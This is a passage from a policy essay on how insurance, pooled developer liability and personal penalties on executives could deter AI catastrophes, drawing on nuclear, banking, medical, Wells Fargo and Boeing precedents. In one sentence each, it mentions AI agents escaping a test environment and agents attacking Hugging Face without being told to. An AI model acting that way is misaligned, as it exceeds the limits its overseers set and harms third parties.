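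A government can require firms to carry insurance, but it can't easily make insurers sell it. After Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, insurers rushed to cover pollution. By 1983 at least a dozen were selling policies, and more than 40 had formed a pool to share the risk. By the end of 1984 the market had collapsed because the London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had pulled out. *Environmental risk management through insurance* counts about eight remaining insurers worldwide. Most covered places like gas stations and dry cleaners, and only two would insure chemical plants.

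Lenders can sometimes monitor firms instead. Bellon (2026), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, studied a 1996 law that made American lenders less exposed to the cost of cleaning up their borrowers' polluted property. Affected borrowers polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%, but their production and employment changed little. Lenders who still faced the risk charged more, and may have used shorter loans to monitor borrowers. Investors in AI companies could play a similar role if they had to pay some of the damages. But they also profit when a company beats its competitors, so they may be less suited than an insurer to restrain it.

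### When insurers reduce risk

Trout tries to explain why insurers make some industries safer but only spread the losses in others. Insurance always creates some moral hazard, so insurers reduce harm only if their efforts more than make up for it. They can charge careless firms more, leave them with part of the loss, audit them, refuse to cover them, or refuse to pay if they break the policy's terms. Some insurers have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation.

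Insurers don't always make the effort. Some have charged too little to win customers, or helped firms avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. An insurer also gets little benefit from safety research that its competitors can use for free. Trout therefore expects the best results for AI from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. It would insure the few major developers against catastrophes only. A monopoly would not have to cut prices to keep its customers, and would benefit from any research it paid for.

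He thinks that this is unlikely to happen unless the government requires it. A broad requirement to carry some insurance would do less, since insurers would concentrate on routine claims. He would also stop developers from satisfying the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that a company owns and uses only for itself, because the developer would then be checking its own work with its own money. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if AI insurance became common, though it did not fund the research.)

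The plan concentrates power in an insurer that the developers would own and that would decide how dangerous each of them is. They might agree to keep premiums low, or the larger ones might set premiums higher than a newcomer could afford. The insurer would also have to price a kind of accident that has never happened.

So far, insurers have been more willing to cover small AI failures than large ones. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London sell policies for businesses whose chatbots make costly mistakes. But in 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

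An exclusion might make a company more careful, since it has to pay for its own mistakes. That works for a wealthy hospital chain, but a small company can still go bankrupt and leave the victim with nothing.

### What nuclear plants share

The American nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accident a reactor could have. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which caps the industry's liability and now spreads much of the cost of a serious accident across all reactor operators.

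The operator of each US nuclear site has to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator pays up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a small surcharge, in yearly instalments, no matter whose reactor failed. With about 95 reactors, this can raise roughly $16 billion in all. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has to decide whether to help the victims.

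The insurers have a reason to inspect the plants, and the operators have a reason to worry about each other. The operators monitor one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that sends experienced staff to evaluate plants. But the shared payments probably did not create this system. Congress added the payments in 1975, and the industry set up the institute only in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. At the time, each operator stood to lose only $5 million per reactor from someone else's accident. The operators probably had more to fear from the public turning against nuclear power and from regulators shutting down their plants.

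The scheme also has the judgment-proof problem built in, because an operator has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $20 billion or $200 billion. The 2011 Fukushima disaster cost Japan many times more than the American fund holds. When another operator has an accident, each operator pays the same charge per reactor, however safely it runs its own plants. No American accident has been expensive enough to require the shared payments, so nobody knows how well they would work.

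### Making rival developers pay

Friedman proposes something similar for frontier AI. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. He bases the idea on the associations through which American states make surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developer A causes $50 billion of damage and can pay only $20 billion. Its rivals B, C and D owe the other $30 billion, in proportion to how risky they are. If B's share is 50%, it pays $15 billion. If B thinks beforehand that this has a 1% chance of happening, its expected loss is $150 million. Giving A a safety tool that halved the chance would cut that expected loss by $75 million, even if A paid nothing for the tool. This incentive is an attractive feature of the proposal, because developers otherwise get little reward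 for safety research that helps their competitors.

Friedman also hopes developers would agree on common safety practices, hire outside auditors and set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. He thinks antitrust law already allows sincere safety agreements, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. An exemption would be risky. If the developers all agreed to test their models for another six months, this could make everybody safer, but it would also protect them from competition and let them keep prices high. A court would have trouble telling whether they had intended to improve safety, limit competition or both.

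Sharing the cost could also make A more careless, because its rivals would pay for part of its mistakes. Friedman's simplest answer is to charge the rivals only after A has run out of money. A then has as much to lose as it does today, and the rivals pay only for losses the victims would otherwise bear. He worries, though, that bankruptcy could destroy a developer close to an important safety discovery, or pass its technology to a less scrupulous buyer. So he also considers charging the rivals earlier and treating their payments as loans that A must repay.

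The formula for dividing the bill could cause more trouble. Friedman suggests estimating a developer's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI, which mostly measure how big the developer is. B's share would stay at 50% however much it spent on testing, and would fall only if B shrank or the others grew. Including safety test results in the formula would give B a better incentive, but the developers would dispute every test.

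B may also find it hard to monitor A, since developers guard how they train their models. B can't inspect a foreign competitor that the law doesn't reach. And if a small new developer with almost no money joined the market, the established developers could end up paying for nearly all the damage it did. They would then have good reason to lobby for rules that kept such firms out, though some of those rules might be sensible.

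Pooling makes A larger in the deterrence formula, so more of the possible disasters add to deterrence. The largest still add nothing, because even the whole industry could not pay for another coronavirus pandemic.

### Why these remedies are partly structural

Bonds, compulsory insurance and shared payments apply to every competitor before anyone has caused harm. A Texas driller that had never polluted still had to buy a bond. Compulsory insurance also works rather like a licence, as it would under Weil's proposal.

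Yet premiums still depend on liability, because an insurer charges for the damages it expects to pay. If courts rarely hold developers responsible, premiums will be low and will not change much. Friedman accepts that his proposal has the same weakness. Even a high premium may not affect when a developer releases a model. A developer that could release a half-tested model in March or a safer one in June will wait only if the insurer charges more for March and the difference exceeds what the developer would earn by releasing first.

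## What happens when the penalty falls on a person

Bonds, insurance and shared payments all affect a company's finances. The law could also threaten the person at the company who approves a half-tested release with a fine, a ban or prison. Whether this prevents any more harm than company liability alone depends largely on what the company wanted that person to do.

### When punishing employees helps

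*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) begins with a firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes. The firm wants careful employees but has limited power over careless ones. It can fire them, but they can find other jobs, and if it sues them, it can collect only the assets it can find. The government can jail people who don't pay a fine, which gives them a reason to empty their savings and borrow from relatives to pay it.

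In one example, an employee might cause an accident that does $500,000 of harm. Taking care costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%, which prevents $15,000 of expected harm. The most the firm can do after an accident is withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000. Carelessness raises the chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, which costs the employee only about $970 on average, so the employee doesn't take care. If the government adds a $100,000 fine, the average cost of carelessness rises to $4,000, and the employee is better off taking care.

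The firm must then pay about $1,000 more in wages, because even a careful employee has a 1% chance of paying the fine. But accidents become so much rarer that the firm's total cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would also subtract the fine from the firm's damages, since otherwise the firm would pay for more than the harm it caused.

One proposal is to punish employees only for negligence, while keeping the firm strictly liable. Employees who take enough care would not be punished, so the government could threaten prison without jailing many people. The argument is weaker if courts make mistakes, because employees may become too cautious or avoid useful work that could get them punished.

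This is a good argument for punishing an engineer who skips a safety check to go home early, but not for punishing a manager who skips it because the company wants to beat a rival. In *Should Firms be Allowed to Indemnify Their Employees for Sanctions?*, Mullin and Snyder (2009) analyse wrongdoing that benefits the firm and that the firm has to pay an employee to commit. They find that the government can usually deter it at the lowest cost by punishing the firm alone.

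The main exception is a firm that cannot pay the penalty. In an earlier draft, *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification*, Mullin and Snyder (2005) show that punishing the employee can then add deterrence, as long as the government catches wrongdoers often enough. The government can still take the employee's savings or freedom after the firm has run out of money. Personal penalties should therefore restrain a thinly funded AI company more than a leading developer.

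### Getting the company to watch its staff

A company can usually see more of what its employees do than a prosecutor can, so company liability works partly by giving the company a reason to monitor them. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) shows how liability can instead discourage monitoring. In its example, five employees of a firm that doesn't monitor them break the law, and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each violation. The firm expects to pay one fine. If the firm monitors its staff, only three of them break the law, but the monitoring produces evidence that raises the chance of detection to one in two. The firm now expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. A higher fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

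A developer that logs everything its staff and agents do has the same problem, which is similar to Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages testing. Arlen and Kraakman propose a heavy penalty for companies that fail to monitor and report, and a lighter one for companies that do both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each violation does $5 million of harm and monitoring costs $5 million. A firm that monitors is fined $10 million per detected violation and expects 1.5 detections, so it expects to pay $15 million in fines plus $5 million for monitoring. A firm that doesn't monitor is fined $30 million per detected violation and expects one detection, so it expects to pay $30 million. Monitoring therefore saves the firm $10 million.

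The lighter penalty still equals the harm from the three remaining violations, so the firm still pays for the harm if it expands a dangerous business. But courts have to distinguish real monitoring from monitoring done for show, which would be hard with AI agents while the standards are still forming.

Lowering a company's fine when it reports its employees also makes the threat of being reported more believable. Employees may otherwise doubt that their company would report them, since a report exposes the company too. However, this does little to deter an employee whose senior managers ordered them to hurry.

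### Who pays the fine

If a company is allowed to reimburse its employees for fines, fining an employee is much the same as fining the company. Mullin and Snyder show that the company will reimburse the whole fine unless the fine is very large.

Most American states allow companies to indemnify their staff in this way. Delaware, where most large listed American companies are incorporated, also lets companies buy insurance for their directors and officers. In a 2002 survey, 98% of American firms with more than 500 shareholders had such insurance. California requires employers to indemnify employees for losses that result directly from doing their jobs, according to the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer. An engineer at a San Francisco AI company who had to pay damages for an ordinary mistake could therefore probably recover the money from the employer.

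State laws forbid indemnification for wilful crimes, but a conviction doesn't always rule it out. Mullin and Snyder cite the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who pointed out that many federal crimes require little or no proof of intent, and that under state law a conviction doesn't by itself show bad faith. In 2003 William Donaldson, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, said that letting companies repay their executives' penalties "just isn't good public policy". In several settlements around that time, the commission required defendants to promise not to claim the money back.

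One reason to allow indemnification is that courts sometimes convict innocent people. An employee of a careful firm would want high pay for taking that risk, which the firm can bear more cheaply. Mullin and Snyder (2010), in *Deterring Nuisance Suits through Employee Indemnification*, add that employees fight baseless lawsuits harder when their company will cover them. However, *Legal Hazard*, an article about executives' defence costs, argues that paying these costs in advance encourages misconduct. It also faults a federal court for ruling that prosecutors could not constitutionally hold such payments against a company.

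Mullin and Snyder find one good reason to ban indemnification. Prosecutors can offer an employee a smaller fine in return for evidence against the company, but the offer is worthless if the company will pay the fine anyway. Because most of the evidence about an AI system is inside the company that built it, an employee's cooperation could be more useful to a prosecutor than the fine.

### Paying someone to take the risk

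Even if the law banned indemnification and insurance, a company could raise an employee's pay in advance to offset the risk of a fine. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the extra $1,000 did not weaken the fine's deterrent effect, because the firm couldn't see whether the employee was careful and so couldn't pay for carelessness. But a developer can see whether its manager approves a release, so it can pay for approval.

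Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model in March instead of June is worth $400 million to a developer, after subtracting any extra damages it expects to pay. The manager who must approve the release estimates a 10% chance of a $150 million fine that nobody is allowed to reimburse. That is an expected loss of $15 million, and the manager wants another $5 million for taking the risk. The developer pays the manager $20 million, releases the model in March and is still $380 million better off. At the same odds, a fine would have to be billions of dollars to stop this release, and hardly any manager could pay that.

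The fine still has some effect because it works like a $20 million charge on releasing early, so it would stop an early release worth only $15 million.

| What the manager risks (invented numbers) | What approval costs the developer | What the developer gains by releasing early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A $150m fine that the developer may repay | $15m in expected repayments | $385m |
| A $150m fine that nobody may repay | $20m in extra pay | $380m |
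| A lifetime ban from the industry | $40m in extra pay | $360m |
| Prison | More than $400m | Nothing, so it waits until June |
| Prison, but another manager would approve for $90m | $90m in extra pay | $310m |

The last row matters because the developer needs only one person to approve the release. If the manager refuses, the developer can give the job to somebody who worries less. A replacement who puts the chance of the $150 million fine at 1% might approve it for $2 million. So when individuals face punishment, the person who takes the danger least seriously can end up making the decision.

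A founder who owns 5% of the developer might not need any extra pay, because they gain $20 million from the early release through their shares.

The example assumes that money can compensate for the penalty, that the developer can choose who is at risk, and that somebody suitable will take the job. The first assumption is weaker for prison. A company can pay people to risk prison, but it can't serve the sentence for them, and some would refuse at any price. A ban from running AI companies may also be hard to compensate for, since some executives care more about building AI than about money.

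If the developer can choose who risks the penalty, it can have a junior employee sign the approval. A law can prevent this by giving the duty to the chief executive and forbidding delegation. That also makes the person who is punished harder to replace. A leading developer could probably find another release manager quickly, but if it pushed out its founder, it might lose investors and senior researchers as well.

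### Blaming whoever was nearest

A penalty can also fall on someone who had little control over the danger. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame while the technology keeps its reputation.

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were sending water to the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for an important supply of cooling water, so the operators relied on another reading, which was wrong. A clogged pipe that helped start the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

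American aviation rules can have a similar effect. The pilot has final authority over an aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working properly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the software. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to tell that the machine had malfunctioned, apart from patients' complaints of pain.

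The 2018 crash of Uber's automated test car, which killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder case because the driver was careless. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The driver was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the crash. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

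The board also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. People who watch a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had done too little about this. The Volvo's own emergency brake was switched off, so the company was relying on the driver as a backup. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" at Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

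Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

Punishing the driver may persuade other test drivers to put their phones away, but it doesn't make a tedious job easier to do well. The case also offers little evidence that her punishment changed Uber, which had restored the Volvo's emergency braking before prosecutors charged her.

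An AI deployer could create a crumple zone by having a person approve whatever an agent does. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example makes a clerk confirm 600 deletions a day. Nobody could check that many records properly, but after a patient missed an operation, the hospital would have a log of the clerk's approval for every deletion.

### The case for holding executives responsible

Personal liability makes most sense for the people who set the deadlines. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, draws on almost a decade of running Nutrafol, a company that sells hair growth supplements. He was legally responsible if the products hurt anyone, and he says this kept him awake at night. He argues that personal exposure makes a company's leader worry about what a testing checklist leaves out and want to hear about problems before managers further down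 have played them down. It also makes the leader willing to slow down, even when that means giving up money or a competitive edge.

Tsetis invests in Anthropic and xAI, so the law he wants could hurt companies he owns shares in, although he thinks it would earn them the public's trust. His evidence is his own experience in an industry where a few months' delay probably matters much less than in frontier AI. He doesn't discuss what happens when a rival's leader is less easily frightened.

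Personal liability may also add some deterrence because, as Arlen and Kraakman point out, companies often reward managers for short-term profits, and managers may have retired or changed jobs by the time the company pays for the harm. An executive who receives a bonus for the March release may not mind much if the developer loses a lawsuit four years later, but would still face a personal penalty after changing jobs.

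In a few areas, including food and drugs, American law already imposes a strong form of personal liability under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The Supreme Court endorsed the doctrine in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and again in *United States v. Park* (1975), holding company officers criminally responsible for violations by their staff. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, explains that the officers need not have taken part in the violation or even known about it. They could defend themselves by showing that they had been powerless to prevent it.

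This design avoids some of the problems with punishing employees. Liability depends on a person's authority, so a company can't easily shift it to a junior employee, and a clerk with no power over the system has a defence. Ignorance of a danger doesn't excuse an officer, so officers have a reason to learn about dangers.

But the penalties can be small. Park, who ran a supermarket chain, was fined $250 over rats in one of its warehouses. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has mostly confined criminal liability without fault to public welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties. If the doctrine covered AI on the same terms, an executive might fear the conviction more than the fine, but probably not enough to give up a $400 million advantage.

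### Whether bad news reaches the top

Tsetis would punish leaders who release systems they know pose serious risks. A rule based on knowledge can discourage leaders from looking for risks, because one who avoids finding out is less likely to be punished than one who asks. He would also punish leaders who underfund their safety teams or ignore the teams' warnings, which would catch some of those who avoided finding out. The responsible corporate officer doctrine deals with the problem more directly, since ignorance alone is no defence.

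Among lower-level employees, personal liability may stop information from reaching managers. An engineer who could go to prison over a mistake has a strong reason to hide it, and colleagues have a reason not to write anything down. Polinsky and Shavell recognise that employees can conceal what they did and that it may be hard to blame one member of a team. They conclude that penalties should be larger to make up for the lower chance of punishment. But larger penalties also give employees more reason to hide their mistakes.

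This could be harmful in AI, where developers depend on staff to report near misses, such as an agent that escapes its test environment without doing damage. Hospitals have a similar problem getting doctors to report mistakes. A law could punish executives while protecting employees who report problems, which would keep much of the benefit Tsetis describes. Even then, an executive who fears punishment might signal to staff that they should report problems by phone, so that there is no written record.

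### Judging the company as a whole

Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, expects AI to make the law focus less on individuals. Traditionally, a court holds a company liable by finding a person who did something wrong and attributing that person's conduct to the company. If an AI system causes harm that nobody intended or foresaw, the court may not find such a person. Petrin shows that courts have so far dealt with this by examining how companies design, test and control their systems. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot, treating the chatbot's output as the airline's.

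Petrin would have companies owe a duty to use AI safely, even if no individual made a mistake. He suggests in a summary of his work, *Corporate Accountability for AI*, that the law may eventually judge managers only by the systems and safeguards they put in place. Slabe's proposal, which also focuses on the company, would create a crime of failing to prevent serious harm from an AI system. A company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. The crime would cover systems used internally, so it could apply to a case like the Hugging Face break-in.

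This approach suits the break-in well, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It also makes it harder for a company to shift blame to a driver or a clerk. But Petrin's argument is weaker for a decision to release a model. A person usually makes that decision on a known date, often after warnings from the safety team, so a court wouldn't have to search for a human act. If only the company is liable, it can weigh the penalty against the $400 million, and the executive who made the decision may lose nothing.

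Under Petrin's approach, managers could still be personally liable for having no working safety system. Directors of Delaware companies already have a mild duty of this kind. They are generally liable only if they utterly failed to set up controls or consciously failed to monitor them, although courts have become more open to claims about risks that are central to the business. Model safety is surely central for a frontier developer. But a board could meet this duty by setting up a reporting system and reading the reports, and still approve the March release.

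## What punishing or removing individuals did in practice

The best evidence on personal penalties comes from banking and medicine, where the law has sometimes exposed one group to a penalty but not a similar one. Comparing the two groups shows whether the threat changed behavior.

### Bankers who married before and after a law

In nineteenth-century New England, a banker could lose a personal fortune if the bank failed. The people who ran banks were shareholders, and under the national banking laws each shareholder could owe an additional amount up to the face value of their shares. A husband's creditors could traditionally take much of his wife's property, until states passed laws that put it out of their reach. These laws protected bankers who married afterwards, but not those who had already married.

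*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used this difference to compare banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law was passed borrowed more relative to their capital, took longer to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a banker owns $20,000 and his wife owns $30,000. A risky loan has a 90% chance of earning him $3,000 and a 10% chance of bankrupting the bank and costing him everything his creditors can reach. If they can reach the whole $50,000, he loses $2,300 on average by making the loan, so he refuses it. If they can reach only his own $20,000, he gains $700 on average, so he makes it.

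Koudijs and colleagues found the strongest effects among the bankers whose liability had fallen most. That pattern is hard to explain by age alone, although bankers who married after a law were probably younger than the others, and younger bankers may take more risks anyway.

### Britain's named managers

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior British bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". In March 2016 Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks, and later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators must approve people for the most senior jobs. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to carry them out properly.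 Firms must certify less senior staff who could do serious damage.

Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* described bankers who tried to avoid the new duties by turning down senior roles or playing down their own importance. That could leave the senior roles to less cautious people, as with the release manager in the earlier example.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, later surveyed 140 firms, and about 95% said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour (*Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, 2020). Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than a tenth of the firms under the regime. A well-chosen sample of that size could still be informative, but the PRA was asking firms it supervises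 whether its own rules worked, which is a bigger problem.

The PRA could not tell whether the regime had led firms to cut executives' pay more often or more deeply after something went wrong. Firms made little use of the system for reporting misconduct to regulators, and managers had become less nervous as they got used to the rules. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and also found more caution about risk, but less evidence of change below senior level, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*.

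These surveys can't show whether banks fail less often or hurt fewer customers. Nearly every British bank came under the regime on the same day, so there was no similar group of banks to compare them with.

One case under the regime resembles the rushed AI releases that people worry about. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system before it was ready, and many of them could not use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure that a key supplier was ready. The regime made it clear whom to pursue. But his fine was modest and came five years after the failure, so it probably would not outweigh strong pressure to launch on time.

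In April 2026 the government and regulators began scaling back the regime. The first changes covered matters such as criminal record checks and paperwork, and most took effect on 24 April, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's policy statement *PS26/6* (2026). The government also wants to take the rules for less senior staff out of legislation and let regulators approve fewer jobs in advance. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that detailed legal requirements had seemed necessary when confidence in financial regulation was low. The aim is to halve the burden on firms while keeping senior managers accountable, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). The reform suggests that the government thinks much of the procedure around personal accountability was more burdensome than it was worth, but it isn't a judgment that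 accountability itself failed.

### Doctors whose patients could not sue

American military hospitals provide a cleaner test. Active-duty soldiers could not sue over negligent treatment by military doctors on a base, but their families and retired soldiers could, as could anyone the military health system sent to a civilian hospital.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared treatment on and off base for active-duty patients and other patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an active-duty patient's hospital stay costs $9,000 on base and $10,000 off base, while other patients' stays cost $9,500 and $10,000. Other patients can sue in both places, so their $500 difference must have some other cause. Subtracting it from the active-duty patients' $1,000 difference leaves $500, or 5% of the off-base cost, as the effect of immunity from lawsuits. Some base hospitals later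 closed, which allowed a second test because active-duty patients moved to places where they could sue.

NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) used data on nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Both methods showed that doctors provided about 5% less inpatient care when patients could not sue. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower. The data showed no sign that patients without the right to sue did worse. Soldiers are healthier than most patients, though, and military doctors are more likely to earn a salary, so other doctors might respond differently.

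The government pays malpractice claims against doctors in military hospitals, so these doctors were not protecting their savings. But according to ACEP Now's *Understanding Medical Liability In Military Medicine*, when a review finds negligence and the government pays, the doctor's name goes into the National Practitioner Data Bank, which can hurt their chances of getting a private-sector job. Reimbursing someone for a fine would not remove a record like that. The risk of such a record may be why the threat of lawsuits still affected these doctors.

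The threat of a lawsuit doesn't always lead to more treatment. In *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, Frakes and Gruber (2020) found more caesarean births when patients could not sue, even though people often blame lawsuits for the number of caesareans. They found no measurable harm to patients.

The extra diagnostic tests seem to contradict Ramakrishnan's worry that liability would discourage AI developers from testing their models. This is probably because medicine has established tests, and a doctor who skips one gives the patient evidence of negligence. AI developers have few tests that a court would expect them to run, so a voluntary test may create more legal risk than it removes. If courts began to expect particular tests, developers might run them more often, including some that did little for safety.

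### Doctors with repeated claims

Malpractice claims rarely remove the doctors who have the most claims against them. Among about 481,000 American doctors, 2.3% had two or more paid claims between 2003 and 2015, and they accounted for 39% of all paid claims. Although doctors with five or more claims had 45% higher odds of leaving medicine than doctors with none, about 93% of them kept practising.

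The doctors who kept practising were no more likely to move to another area. Hospitals must check the national data bank before letting a doctor work there, which probably makes it harder to start again elsewhere. But doctors with five or more claims had more than twice the odds of moving into solo practice, where no colleagues see their work every day. A hospital that pushes out a risky doctor can protect its own patients while leaving the doctor's future patients less protected.

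These figures don't show what effect the claims had, because a doctor with five claims may differ from other doctors in many ways. They also don't measure whether careful doctors practise differently because they fear a first claim.

### Wells Fargo fired thousands and kept its targets

The next three cases follow companies that punished or removed individuals. Such cases can show how an outcome happens but not how common it is, because people remember the dramatic ones and nobody has counted the companies that quietly fixed a problem after firing someone.

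For years, the American bank Wells Fargo pushed its branch staff to meet a goal of selling eight products to each household. Some staff met their targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank fired about 5,300 people for this between 2011 and 2016, but kept the targets.

These penalties fell on the staff personally, and nobody reimbursed them for losing their jobs. But staff could also lose their jobs for missing a target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a banker who opens fake accounts to meet the targets has a 3% chance of being caught and fired, while one who misses the targets has a 20% chance of losing the job. An honest banker who can't meet the targets is then more likely to be out of work than one who fakes accounts. Firing the people who get caught doesn't change those odds for whoever replaces them.

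The dismissals may even have helped keep the sales targets in place. In a 2015 internal email, the chief executive, John Stumpf, pointed out that only about 1% of staff lost their jobs for gaming the system. He treated this as evidence that the bank wasn't forcing people to sell products customers didn't need. A small number of firings can make it look as if only a few employees are dishonest, even when many more are cheating without getting caught.

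The bank ended its sales targets after the scandal became national news. On 8 September 2016, it agreed to pay $185 million to settle with two federal agencies and Los Angeles. Five days later it announced that it would end the targets, and they were gone by 1 October. The payment was less than 1% of a year's profit, so bad publicity and the threat of further action probably influenced the decision more.

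The heaviest penalties on executives came after the bank dropped the targets, so they are not a simple explanation for that decision, although the executives may have anticipated trouble. Stumpf gave up $41 million in share awards on 27 September and resigned in October. In 2020 a regulator fined him $17.5 million and banned him from banking for life. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, lost tens of millions of dollars in pay and later pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

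In February 2018 the Federal Reserve went further and barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets, according to Schroeder and Anand's *Fed lifts Wells Fargo’s asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal* (2025). To get the cap lifted, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and have an outside party review the changes. The Federal Reserve also told the bank to replace three board members, according to ICBA's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

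The cap lasted until June 2025. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* (2025) reports that other large American banks grew by 18.5% to 141.8% during this period, while Wells Fargo barely grew.

Unlike a fine, a growth cap gives a bank a continuing reason to fix its problems quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cap costs the bank $500 million in profit each year until it fixes them. Fixing them a year sooner would save it $500 million. A $3.5 billion fine would cost as much as seven years under the cap, but once the bank had paid, the fine would give it no further reason to hurry.

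Barr (2025), in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, credits management, the board and strict supervision for the bank's progress. Barr is a Federal Reserve governor, so he was partly judging his own institution's work. The repairs took seven years, and Wells Fargo had to change its leaders as well as its controls, so we can't tell from this case how much the asset cap achieved on its own. When the Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap, other parts of the 2018 order stayed in force until the bank met their conditions.

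The cap also left rivals free to expand. That mattered little for the fake accounts, which were Wells Fargo's problem. A similar cap on one AI developer would slow it down, but its competitors could take its customers.

### Boeing and the technical pilot

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus had started selling a more fuel-efficient version of its competing plane. Updating the 737 was quicker than designing a new aircraft. Airlines also wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing had agreed to charge Southwest Airlines $1 million less per plane if the MAX required such training.

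The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings set off the software on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to victims' families and a $243.6 million fine. The agreement stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

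Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot for the MAX. He had dealt with the FAA over pilot training and persuaded it to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Prosecutors accused him of hiding how much the software had changed. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had not told him everything and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

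Convicting Forkner might have made other employees more honest with regulators. But he had not designed the software, chosen to rely on one sensor or negotiated the contract with Southwest, so punishing him would have left the people who made those decisions unpunished.

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in December 2019. He left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later fined him $1 million for misleading investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. His successor, Dave Calhoun, had sat on Boeing's board since 2009.

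The pressure to build planes quickly continued after all of this. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. Mike Whitaker, who then ran the FAA, said Boeing had prioritized production over safety and quality.

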